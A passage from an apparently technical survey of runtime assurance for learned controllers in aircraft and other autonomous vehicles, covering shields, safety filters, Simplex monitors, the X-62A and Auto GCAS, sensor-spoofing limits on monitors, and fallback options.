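A barrier function suits quantities that change smoothly, such as distance and speed. Many decisions are instead choices from a list, such as whether to continue to the next waypoint, wait or return. For these, engineers can build a shield, which removes every option that could lead to a broken rule. According to Oh and colleagues, a shield works on a simplified model with a finite number of states, whereas a safety filter works directly on the original system, which is usually continuous.

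The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. Suppose a wingman must never run out of fuel away from its base:

G (fuel > 0 or at base)

where G means "always". Each leg of the route burns one unit of fuel, and so does waiting. The wingman is three legs from base with four units left, and the learned controller can choose to go one leg further out, wait or return.

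Flying another leg out breaks no rule yet, but it would leave the wingman four legs from base with three units of fuel, so it would run out one leg short. The shield therefore removes that option. Waiting would leave the wingman three legs from base with three units, which is just enough to get back, so the shield allows it. If the wingman waits, its only option on the next turn is to return.

To build the shield, a program lists every combination of distance and fuel and marks those that break the rule. It then marks every combination from which all the options lead to a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked combinations are the safe set in discrete form. Ten distances and ten fuel levels give 100 combinations for one aircraft, 10,000 for two in one table, and a million for three, so shields work best on small, high-level decisions. The simplified model must also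 match real conditions. If a headwind can double the fuel burned on a leg, the designer must build the table for that case.

Temporal logic can also specify the order of events. The rule "(not release) until authorised" forbids releasing a weapon before an authorisation arrives, and a shield enforces it by keeping "release" off the list of allowed actions until then. The shield does not assess whether the authorisation was a good decision.

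### Training with the filter running

The designer also has to decide whether to run the filter during training. If it runs, the controller gets no data on the consequences of bad commands, so it may learn to rely on the filter for safety. But the filter may keep changing the controller's commands later if it was left out of training.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) reports on 880 agents trained to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Some agents trained with no protection, some with a run-time assurance mechanism, and some with a mechanism and a penalty each time it intervened. The researchers repeated every arrangement from ten random starting points and tested each trained agent 100 times, with the mechanism on and with it off.

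They count an agent as dependent if it needs the mechanism to behave safely and successfully. Their answer to whether agents become dependent was "sometimes". These are the success rates for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation and a mechanism that simulated a backup manoeuvre in each cycle:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success, mechanism on | Success, mechanism off |
|---|---|---|---|
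| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The penalty made dependence less likely but did not eliminate it in two-dimensional docking. Agents trained in the same way from different random starting points also differed in whether they became dependent. Dependence was more common with proximal policy optimisation than with the off-policy method also tested.

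Success rates can hide an agent's dependence on the mechanism. In another version of two-dimensional docking, the mechanism used a safe set that the researchers had computed in advance. Agents trained with the mechanism but without a penalty docked 85% of the time with it on and 83% with it off. With it off, however, they broke the speed limits on about 155 of an average 230 steps. Agents that had also received the penalty broke them on about one step in 565.

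In the worst arrangement, the training data recorded the mechanism's corrected command as if the agent had chosen it. The mechanism then intervened on almost every step in that version of the task, and no agent docked.

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that the best agents were those trained with a penalty for violations and no safety mechanism. They ranked the agents by how well they performed with the mechanism off. That test makes sense for a mechanism that might fail or be switched off, but it is less clearly suited to a filter that stays on for the life of the system.

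Oh and colleagues proved that training under a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance if the same filter stays on in use. A perfect filter changes a command only if it would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. Because the filter never alters a safe command, every policy that always acts safely is still available to the learner and earns the same reward. The filter turns every other policy into a safe one, so none of them can score higher than the best safe policy. The best policy under the filter, run with the filter on, therefore performs as well as the best safe policy without it.

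The tests used a simulated car with two tasks and five random starting points. A filter that checked each command by simulating a stop allowed no violations during training, and the car performed as well as or better than cars trained by standard methods. A filter based on a learned estimate of the safe set allowed some violations, but fewer than the standard methods did.

In air combat, an opponent could exploit a cautious controller. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk with four-legged robots that try to cross each other's line on a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of simulated games against a pool of nine methods and avoided violations in 90%.

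The researchers then added the same filter to policies trained without it. In the game where both robots had the same task, the share of games without a violation rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed far below 76.5%. In a version with an attacker and a defender, one method's win rate fell from 68% to 46%, with no gain in safety. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervenes often and makes them play worse.

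The filter in these experiments was itself a trained network. Violations in one game out of ten are far too many for an aircraft flying beside a crewed one. Results were similar against a human opponent, with violations in two of ten trials when the robot attacked and one of ten when it defended.

Other work mostly favours training with the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports faster learning, better final performance and less chattering, the jerky motion that results when the filter keeps changing the controller's commands. In an experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), a reward for stability could not replace the filter during training. *FAITH* (2026) describes a method in which the policy adapts to the filter's interventions without a safety term in its reward.

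The disagreement with Hamilton and colleagues is largely about whether the filter stays on after training. The controller should train with the filter if it will always be on, but if it may be off, the designer needs to penalize interventions and run a test with the filter off that counts violations as well as successes. A designer can train with the filter and also take these precautions, though the penalty may reduce performance somewhat. In two-dimensional docking, it lowered success with the filter on from 92% to 73%.

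### Which rules a filter can enforce

A filter needs a measure of how close the system is to breaking the rule, a model of how each command changes that measure, and, for every state in the safe set, a command that keeps the system safe. Rules about separation, altitude, speed and geography usually meet these conditions. If every command must pass the filter before it reaches the actuators, a learned command cannot override a limit, which is the failure called the outranked rule.

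The filter cannot correct a wrong input. If an image recogniser misjudges the distance to the leader, the filter will solve its minimisation correctly for the wrong distance. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that later stages should not treat a perception network's output as fact. In their design, a component that reports a pedestrian also reports its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which the report is reliable, and outputs "unknown" when those conditions fail. A filter can subtract an error bound from an estimated distance, but has no comparable way to handle uncertainty about the label "military vehicle", though it can refuse to act on "unknown".

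Conditions that need judgement do not meet the first requirement. No sensor can supply h for the rule against excessive harm to civilians, although the third requirement looks easy to meet because a weapon can usually hold its fire. If a trained network estimated h, the filter would reliably enforce that estimate even when it was wrong. Zheng and colleagues would apply formal checks wherever engineers can specify correct behaviour, which they cannot do for this rule.

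Engineers can set measurable limits on what a learned controller may do. They can confine an armed aircraft to an approved area and period, cap the number of weapons it may release, and require authorisation for each one. These limits reduce the harm a bad judgement can do, but they do not prevent bad judgements within them. Holding fire can also cause harm, since a Patriot battery that waits for approval may let a ballistic missile through.

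### Checking the whole mission

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the filter to cases where a car drives safely but to the wrong place. The paper describes a mission by its required checkpoints, its goal, the areas the car must not enter and a remaining budget. At each step, a monitor simulates the proposed command several steps ahead. If the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission, the monitor replaces the command with a cautious one that follows the lane and slows down.

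Researchers tested a new monitor in a driving simulator by inserting faults into the high-level commands, so that the car skipped a checkpoint, entered a forbidden area or wasted its budget. In 108 runs for each method, the car completed 44% of missions without protection, 73% with the new monitor, and 44% with a conventional mechanism that checked only for driving hazards. The conventional mechanism detected none of the mission faults.

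Most of these commands came from hand-written rules. In a smaller trial of 36 runs, a network trained by reinforcement learning supplied them instead. The new monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%, while the rate with the conventional mechanism was 25%. With so few runs, the new monitor's true success rate could be between about 61% and 89%.

The car completed 52% of missions with a one-step forecast, 72% with four steps and 73% with eight, so looking beyond four steps added little. On runs without faults, the monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. The success rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs, so those percentages are rough.

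Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed missions, and the monitor had intervened in all of them. The car broke a driving-safety limit in 24. Tsai and Hariri mainly blame the fallback, which could not get the car back on course in dense traffic, although in nine cases the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all.

The method would transfer naturally to a wingman, since waypoints, forbidden zones and fuel are all measurable. It would catch a network that kept perfect separation but flew too far to get home. But it would also hold the wingman to a mission that no longer made sense. If the leader's pilot ejected, their comrades might want the wingman to abandon its waypoints and circle overhead, but the monitor would reject this as a failure to complete the mission unless somebody changed the mission first.

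### Building in the commander's intent

*Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), an opinion piece by Annett and Giordano in Breaking Defense, goes further and proposes encoding the commander's intent in the software. It argues that a human who approves only the final strike comes in too late, because the software has by then positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving few options. Requiring approval for every earlier step would give up the speed that made the software attractive. Designers would therefore translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights before the operation, so that it shapes every automated decision.

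They describe the system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f is the frequency at which something changes. Intent, policy and long-term objectives change slowly, so they are low-frequency components, while reactions to local events are high-frequency ones. A weighting function, W(f), preserves the slow components and strengthens or weakens the fast ones according to the situation. For a wingman, "protect the leader" would be a slow component and a sudden turn to avoid a missile a fast one. They also plan to use fuzzy logic, which lets a condition be partly true, so that authority can shift by degrees between human and machine.

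The article reports no test, and its mathematics is still imprecise. The text defines S(f) as the behaviour that results from applying the weights, but the figure caption defines it as supervisory constraints. Anyone building a filter from this description would first have to decide which definition is meant.

Sorting behaviour by frequency is also a problem because how fast something changes is a poor guide to how much authority it should have. An order to cease fire is sudden and must take full effect at once. A scheme that preserves slow components might preserve a gradual drift towards a border. Annett and Giordano could answer that the weights depend on context, so designers can give a cease-fire order full weight whatever its frequency, but the designers would then have written a rule for cease-fire orders, and the spectrum would add nothing to it.

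Like soft constraints, weights also let a controller give up what they protect in exchange for other gains. But the proposal includes constraints as well as weights, so designers could leave the firm limits to safety filters and shields and use weights only for preferences, such as how much fuel to spend on a better position. That version seems workable and is close to what engineers already do.

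The hardest objection is that a designer can encode only what somebody has thought of, while an order also depends on unwritten background. Annett and Giordano, who criticize final approval, fairly reply that a commander asked only to approve or reject one proposed strike cannot supply much of that background either, and that early guidance at least affects the choices that led to the strike. This supports adding early guidance but does not justify dropping final approval, which may be the only point at which a person notices that the situation has changed.

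Annett and Giordano accept that their scheme moves responsibility. Command would include setting the constraints, validating them and deciding when control may shift. A commander can take responsibility for a geofence after looking at a map. To take responsibility for a weighting function, the commander would need a way to see how the aircraft's behavior changes when a weight goes from 0.6 to 0.7.

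## Monitors that decide when to take control away

Safety filters mostly adjust a learned controller's commands and leave it in charge. In each cycle of the control loop, a monitor instead either lets the learned controller continue or switches control to a fallback, which may be a simpler program, a fixed manoeuvre or a human. Switching is cruder than filtering, but two systems with long records on fighter aircraft work this way.

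### The Simplex architecture

Many of these monitors follow Simplex, a design from the 1990s. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, credits it to Seto and colleagues and to Sha. Simplex was originally meant to let people try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. Perception Simplex, the obstacle check for cars, is a later adaptation.

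A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that nobody has verified and a simple controller that engineers have verified, but which does the job less well or only brings the system to a halt. A decision module (the monitor) passes one controller's command to the actuators. The simple controller computes a command in every cycle so that it can take over at once.

Engineers therefore have to verify the simple controller and the decision module, but not the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a second approach, in which engineers make no assumptions about the fallback either. The system simulates the fallback during operation and keeps the latest trajectory that was safe in simulation, so it can return to it at any time.

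The switch also protects against late commands. Nesti and colleagues point out that networks usually run on hardware and software built for good average speed, so the delay before each output can vary widely. If the network's command misses its deadline, the system can use the simple controller's command instead.

### The switching test

In each cycle, the monitor predicts where the learned controller's command would take the system, checks whether the fallback could still recover from there, and switches to the fallback if it could not. The vehicle from the braking example needs a distance of v²/2 to stop from speed v. Suppose the monitor checks it every 0.2 seconds, and it is 8 units from the obstacle, moving at 3.5, with the learned controller still commanding full acceleration.

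| Check | Predicted distance | Predicted speed | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.28 | 3.7 | 6.85 | Learned controller continues |
| Second | 6.52 | 3.9 | 7.61 | Fallback brakes |

At the second check the vehicle is still at 7.28, where the fallback needs 6.85, so it stops with 0.43 to spare.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that the common shortcut of checking only whether the predicted state breaks the rule is unsafe. In the example, a monitor that takes this shortcut would allow the second command, and the vehicle would then hit the obstacle at a speed of about 1.5 even under full braking. A longer forecast doesn't guarantee safety either, because a fast enough vehicle can become unable to avoid a collision that is still beyond the end of the forecast.

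The correct test uses a *recoverable set*, R, which is a safe set for one particular fallback. From every state in R, that fallback keeps the system in R. If q is the present state and D(q, U) the state that the untrusted command U leads to, then

if D(q, U) is in R, the learned controller acts; otherwise the fallback acts

A system that starts in R never leaves it, because in every cycle either the learned command leads to a state in R or the fallback keeps the system there. In practice the monitor has only a rough estimate of q, so it has to predict a region of possible states and switch to the fallback if any part of that region lies outside R.

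This test can also stop a learned controller that was doing nothing wrong. Suppose a wingman's learned controller could fly it perfectly through a narrow valley, but the fallback could not get it out from halfway through. The monitor would still forbid the valley. Underestimating R can also reduce performance, because the monitor then switches earlier than it needs to.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, address the second problem by calculating the recoverable region more tightly and using several fallbacks, since one fallback may recover where another cannot. They tested the design in simulation and on a wheeled robot whose learned controller had been trained by imitation. A correct switching decision is useless if it arrives too late, so the worst-case time matters most. It was 4.13 milliseconds, less than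 a tenth of the control cycle, and the average was 0.028 milliseconds.

The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. If it returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, the system may switch back and forth between controllers at the edge of the safe set. In the alternative, which Hobbs and colleagues call *latched*, the fallback keeps control until the system meets a separate release condition, such as being on a course that no longer leads to a collision.

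### What a monitor can watch

Collins Aerospace built several monitors into one demonstration for a DARPA programme. A network estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centre line from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, sorts the possible monitors by what they watch:

- An input monitor looks for images of a kind the network handles badly, such as a runway in low sun.
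- An internal-state monitor looks for patterns of activity inside the network that have gone with errors or low confidence.
- An output monitor looks for impossible or inconsistent results, such as a centre line that jumps three metres between frames.
- A system-state monitor checks the safety rule itself, for example whether the aircraft is still on the runway.

Input and internal-state monitors can give the earliest warning, but like the detectors for unfamiliar images described earlier, they miss many errors. An output monitor can't catch a wrong answer that looks plausible. A system-state monitor catches dangerous drift whatever its cause, but it has to act while there is still room to stop.

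Collins relied on system-state monitors to intervene. Three of them used conventional algorithms to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line. The preferred monitor used satellite navigation. When that was missing or less accurate, the system used a second monitor, which detected edges in the camera image to find the painted line. The third, a last resort, worked from measured accelerations. Its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² puts the estimate 2.5 metres out after ten seconds and 10 metres after twenty.

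The monitors could slow the aircraft as well as stop it. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, and the network's estimate may improve in the extra time. Slowing down therefore avoids some needless stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is itself a hazard. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, and Collins used it only to help the aircraft resume after an intervention.

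Collins deliberately trained the network badly so that it would make errors. It trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The runs show that a monitor can contain the effects of distribution shift without detecting the shift. But Collins introduced a fault it already expected, and Cofer doesn't report how often the monitors intervened late or unnecessarily.

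### The X-62A and its safety trips

The U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School uses the X-62A, the modified two-seat F-16 from DARPA's learned-agent flights, to test flight control software. The aircraft's monitoring system was proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to a human safety pilot. In 2022 the aircraft received new computers that could run learned models, but the school did not change the safety trips.

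The system has to trip before the aircraft reaches the limit, because the recovery takes a moment. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially".

Learned agents first flew the aircraft on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. Some agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, and others dogfought computer-generated aircraft. Engineers could swap agents in minutes, and could update an agent with data from a flight and fly it again within hours. An official on one of the programmes credited the safety trips for this, saying that the updates raised no airworthiness or safety issues.

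*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team behind the 2023 dogfights with a crewed F-16 changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or about 5,000 lines per flight. That pace would be hard to sustain if engineers had to prove the agent safe again after every change. The 21 flights probably include some of the 12 from December.

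The team began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, they would have closed the gap in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who needs two seconds to react could not have corrected a wrong turn at that point.

Kohler also reports that the pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but Kohler does not count the automatic safety trips, which are separate from the switch, so the automatic system could still have cut the agent off during a dogfight. Even if all 21 flights had included a dogfight, never using the switch would be compatible with a true rate of use of up to 13 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence. The agents also changed between flights, so the flights did not all test the same software.

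Later flights widened the range of tasks. On 2 May 2024 Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall rode in the front seat during simulated combat. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the flight, according to Hatch and Kozaitis in *Air Force Aircraft Incorporates Machine Learning To Test Cutting-Edge Capabilities*. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that the school's students had flown missile-evasion agents through more than 100 test points, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

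In April 2026, an agent used data from a real infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards a live target, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, apparently from the same campaign. Earlier flights had not depended on real sensors. A parallel project tested additional safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that their users set.

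Gray told The Air Current that all of these flight tests were "low risk", no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. That describes the agent, the safety trips and the pilot together, and does not show how safe the agent would be on its own. The agents also flew under tightly constrained conditions, on a type of aircraft whose behaviour engineers have known for decades. Setting 200 limits correctly would be harder on a new uncrewed jet.

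Limits on the aircraft's motion also can't detect an agent that flies smoothly towards the wrong target. Because every safety trip ended with a human at the controls, the flights don't show whether an uncrewed wingman could recover by itself.

### Auto GCAS and the cost of acting too soon

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from a human pilot who is about to hit the ground. It has no learned component, but its monitor applies the same test. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The aircraft then rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g.

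In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" three times. Auto GCAS took over during the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

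Warnings could not have saved the student. A pilot who blacks out under high g is incapacitated for an average of 12 seconds and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). At 900 feet per second, the aircraft would fall more than 24,000 feet in those 27 seconds.

Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that always intervened early would prevent more crashes but also interrupt deliberate low flying. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

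To find out what counts as too early, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured *time available*, which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds available. At the average rate of descent in the 2016 dive, 1.5 seconds is about 1,350 feet.

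Measurement uncertainty forces a choice between the two kinds of error. Suppose the monitor takes control when the predicted recovery path clears the ground by less than a chosen buffer, and its clearance estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 50 feet. Suppose also that a pilot makes intentional low passes with a true clearance of 200 feet.

| Buffer | Chance of acting too late in a real dive | Chance of a needless takeover on a low pass |
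|---|---|---|
| 50 feet | 16% | 0.1% |
| 100 feet | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 150 feet | 0.1% | 16% |

Changing the buffer makes one error less likely but the other more likely, while better measurements make both less likely. If the standard deviation falls to 25 feet, each error has about a 0.003 per cent chance of occurring with a 100-foot buffer. Auto GCAS lets the pilot select a smaller buffer for low flying, which gives less protection.

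The system has a good record, although counts of the aircraft it has saved differ. In 2022 the U.S. Air Force credited it with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that Lockheed Martin considered only one of the three F-22 incidents a definite save, which puts the total between 13 and 15 aircraft. In 2026 Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* still listed 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground.

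The record is strong evidence that a monitor and a fixed manoeuvre can work in service. It applies only partly to learned controllers, because human pilots are afraid of hitting the ground and rarely need the monitor to intervene. A network trained with a weak penalty for low altitude might fly near the limit on every mission and so test the monitor far more often than any pilot has.

The U.S. Navy tested a related system, ATAWS, for its older F/A-18 Hornets between 2023 and 2025. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes 64 flights, 16 of which focused on false warnings and needless recoveries. Aviation Week reports that the Navy will also install Auto GCAS on its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

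### One needless takeover every three hours

A monitor that is almost never wrong can still interrupt too often, because it makes so many decisions. Suppose it checks the aircraft ten times a second, and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm:

checks per hour: 10 × 3,600 = 36,000

false alarms per hour: 36,000 / 100,000 = 0.36

A monitor that checks the learned controller 10 times a second, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm at each check, would take over needlessly once every 2.8 flight hours on average. A fleet of 150 uncrewed wingmen, each flying an hour a day, would have 54 needless takeovers a day. If the controller needed stopping once in 1,000 flight hours, 360 of every 361 takeovers would be needless. Reducing needless takeovers to one in 10,000 flight hours would require a false-alarm chance of 1 in 360 million per check.

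One remedy is to require two alarms in a row before the monitor takes control. If the errors in successive checks are independent, the chance of two in a row is 1 in 10 billion, and a needless takeover happens about once in 280,000 flight hours. Waiting for the second alarm delays the takeover by a tenth of a second, or 90 feet in a dive like the one in 2016.

But successive checks usually share their errors. A faulty position fix may last two seconds or more, and a monitor that checks ten times a second will then get the same wrong answer at least twenty times. If a false alarm has an even chance of lasting into the next check, requiring two alarms in a row before a takeover only halves the number of needless takeovers. The simple calculation also overstates the number of takeovers when false alarms come in bursts, because twenty in a row cause only one takeover.

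Flight tests alone can't confirm a low rate of needless recoveries. If the Navy's 16 flights had lasted an hour and a half each and produced none, the true rate could still have been as high as one every eight hours, at 95 per cent confidence. The Navy's pilots flew over terrain chosen to provoke false alarms, so each hour was more informative than an hour of ordinary flying. They also checked that the aircraft behaved as it did in the simulator, where many more hours can be flown.

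### Verifying the monitor

Cofer raises the most basic objection to this approach, that engineers may not be able to build a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the learned component. If they can't, they have only moved the verification problem from the learned component to the monitor and fallback.

Engineers can usually prove that software monitoring limits on speed, height and position meets its specification. Collins used formal specifications to generate the software that chose between its monitors and the software that ordered the aircraft to slow or halt, along with a proof that the software met those specifications. Nobody can produce such a proof for a network that steers from camera images.

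The objection gets stronger as the task gets more realistic. Nesti and colleagues built one Simplex system for a balancing pendulum and another for a small rover with a camera and lidar. For the pendulum, they could calculate a region from which the simple controller was certain to recover. For systems too complex for that calculation, they recommend an envelope of hand-chosen limits on speed and distance from obstacles, which is what they used for the rover. The fallback prevented failures in both experiments, but how well an envelope works depends on the judgement of the people who chose its limits.

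Miller and colleagues trained a neural network to switch between hand-written controllers, so the switch was the only learned part. In simulations of vehicles and aircraft following a leader, the two conventional forecast monitors sometimes allowed a safety violation. The trained switch allowed none, and it often increased the use of the untrusted controller by more than 50 per cent. The mathematical guarantee covers only the best possible switching policy, which training may not find, so the evidence for the trained switch comes from tests. An engineer who uses it to supervise a learned controller would have to verify two networks, and the switch alone had between about 530,000 and 2.1 million parameters.

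A verified monitor can also fail because of the software around it. Nesti and colleagues put the network and the monitor on the same chip but separated them with a hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The network ran under Linux on one side, and the sensors, actuators, monitor and fallback were on the other, so a crash or cyberattack on the network's side could not reach them directly.

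### Shared sensors and false measurements

Isolating the software doesn't help if the monitor and the learned controller depend on the same faulty sensor, because the monitor will not detect the fault.

Engineers can give the monitor different sensors from the network's, as Collins did with satellite navigation and accelerometers. Collins's camera-based monitor offers less protection, because glare that confuses the network may also hide the painted line from the edge detector. Engineers can also check the measurements for missing or unreasonable values. Hobbs and colleagues describe a navigation fault that could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so Auto GCAS does not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A conscious pilot can still watch for the ground then, but nobody would if a learned controller were flying.

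Faked measurements are harder to handle than faults because an enemy can choose the values that do the most damage. Suppose a monitor has two height sensors, one of which an enemy may control, and they read 500 feet and 2,000 feet. Either the aircraft is dangerously low and the second reading is false, or it is safely high and the first is false. The readings are the same in both cases, so no software can use them to tell which is true. If the monitor takes control, it will sometimes do so needlessly, and if it doesn't, it will sometimes let the aircraft crash. A third sensor would help if the enemy could control only one of the three, because the other two would agree and the monitor could rely on their reading.

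Al-Eryani generalises this argument for learned controllers in mobile phone networks. If an attacker controls q measurement channels, a monitor that switches only when the system has left its safe region can guarantee safety if and only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be calculated after any 2q channels are removed. If all the sensors measure the same thing, there must be at least 2q + 1 of them. The proof that this condition is sufficient assumes noise-free measurements, but the attack that shows it is necessary works at any noise level.

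Engineers can make a monitor tolerate more corrupted channels in two ways. They can have it estimate only the quantity in the safety rule, which takes fewer good measurements than reconstructing the system's full state. In Al-Eryani's example, this raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from one to two or three, depending on the rule. Engineers can also add sensors that the attacker cannot influence. With three such measurements, the monitor could tolerate corruption of all six untrusted channels instead of two. On an aircraft, accelerometers could serve as these sensors because they receive no outside signal, although their errors grow with time.

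These numbers are sensitive to modelling errors. Al-Eryani found that an error of less than one per cent in the system model could change the calculated tolerance threefold. Aircraft designers would also have to work out which sensors an enemy could reach.

When a monitor has too few trustworthy measurements, its safest policy is to take control from the learned controller whenever the readings could indicate a dangerous state. An enemy then cannot hide a real danger, but can trigger a takeover by bringing the system close to its limit, even without falsifying a measurement. For example, if an enemy pilot flies at a wingman and forces it towards its separation limit, the monitor will remove the learned controller from control based on accurate readings.

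## Fallbacks, human takeover and the power to switch protection off

When a monitor takes control away from a learned controller, the fallback must get the machine somewhere safe and keep it there.

### Reachable, and safe once reached

Hobbs and colleagues use the term *backup set* for a group of states in which a machine can remain safely, such as standing still in a clear area or circling in empty sky. Suppose the fallback takes over in state x, and φ(t; x) is the state it reaches t seconds later. The fallback is safe from x if

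φ(t; x) is within the limits at every moment from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) is in the backup set

A wingman's fallback might be to fly to a holding circle. At 150 metres per second, with a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s² (about 1 g), the circle has a radius of 2.25 kilometres. The wingman cannot reach safety if a ridge blocks the way, and it will break a rule while circling if part of the circle lies across a border.

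A backup set reduces computation because the software only has to simulate the T seconds the machine needs to reach it. Smaller backup sets are easier to find, but the machine takes longer to reach them, and longer forecasts are less accurate.

"Remain safely" is a hard condition for an aircraft to meet because circling burns fuel. A wingman with fuel for 20 minutes can circle safely for less than that, and then needs a second fallback. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that avoids this problem by circling another on an ellipse with its engines off, but its speed must match the ellipse exactly. Under their equations of motion, an error of one centimetre per second along the orbit makes the ellipse drift by about 160 metres every 90 minutes, perhaps into the other spacecraft. They therefore recommend either a controller that steers the machine back to the backup set or a larger set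 that leaves room for error.

### Where each fallback goes wrong

Stopping suits ground vehicles, boats and helicopters, which can stay in one place. An uncrewed supply truck that loses track of the road can halt and wait for help. But on a railway crossing or under artillery fire, the truck would be safer if it kept moving.

Fixed-wing aircraft have to loiter instead, and boats can hold position, which is dangerous if other traffic can't see them. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) describes a research boat belonging to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, that collided with a 45-foot pleasure boat in August 2024. The research boat was in a mode that returned it to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, it had no horn, and it could not assess nearby traffic. A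 remote pilot was monitoring it from shore, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found this monitoring passive and insufficient. The boat was holding position as its assigned task, not as a fallback, and it had no software, learned or otherwise, that could make navigational decisions, but a boat holding position as a fallback would face the same danger.

Returning to base requires fuel, a known position and a safe route. An enemy who jams satellite navigation can leave the aircraft without a known position. The route home may also lead past friendly air defences, as it did for the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

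Holding fire is the obvious fallback for a weapon, but it works only before launch. After that, the operator needs a way to abort the missile in flight. An armed wingman also needs a separate fallback for its flight path, because holding fire does not steer the aircraft. For a battery under missile attack, holding fire may be the most dangerous choice.

The last option is to hand control to a human, who may understand the situation better than any program. This is wrong when the person has too little time, has not been following events or cannot reach the machine.

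### When communications fail

According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Coast Guard* (2024), the International Maritime Organization holds that all current autonomous ships should have a human who is in control or can take control if needed. A ship with nobody aboard cannot meet this condition while its data link is down, so it needs an automatic fallback.

The machine must first detect that the link is down. A control station can send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and the machine can start a timer when the signal stops. With a ten-second timer, a wingman flying at 200 metres per second covers two kilometres on its last orders before it reacts. A one-second timer cuts this to 200 metres, but a brief fade in the signal may then send the wingman home.

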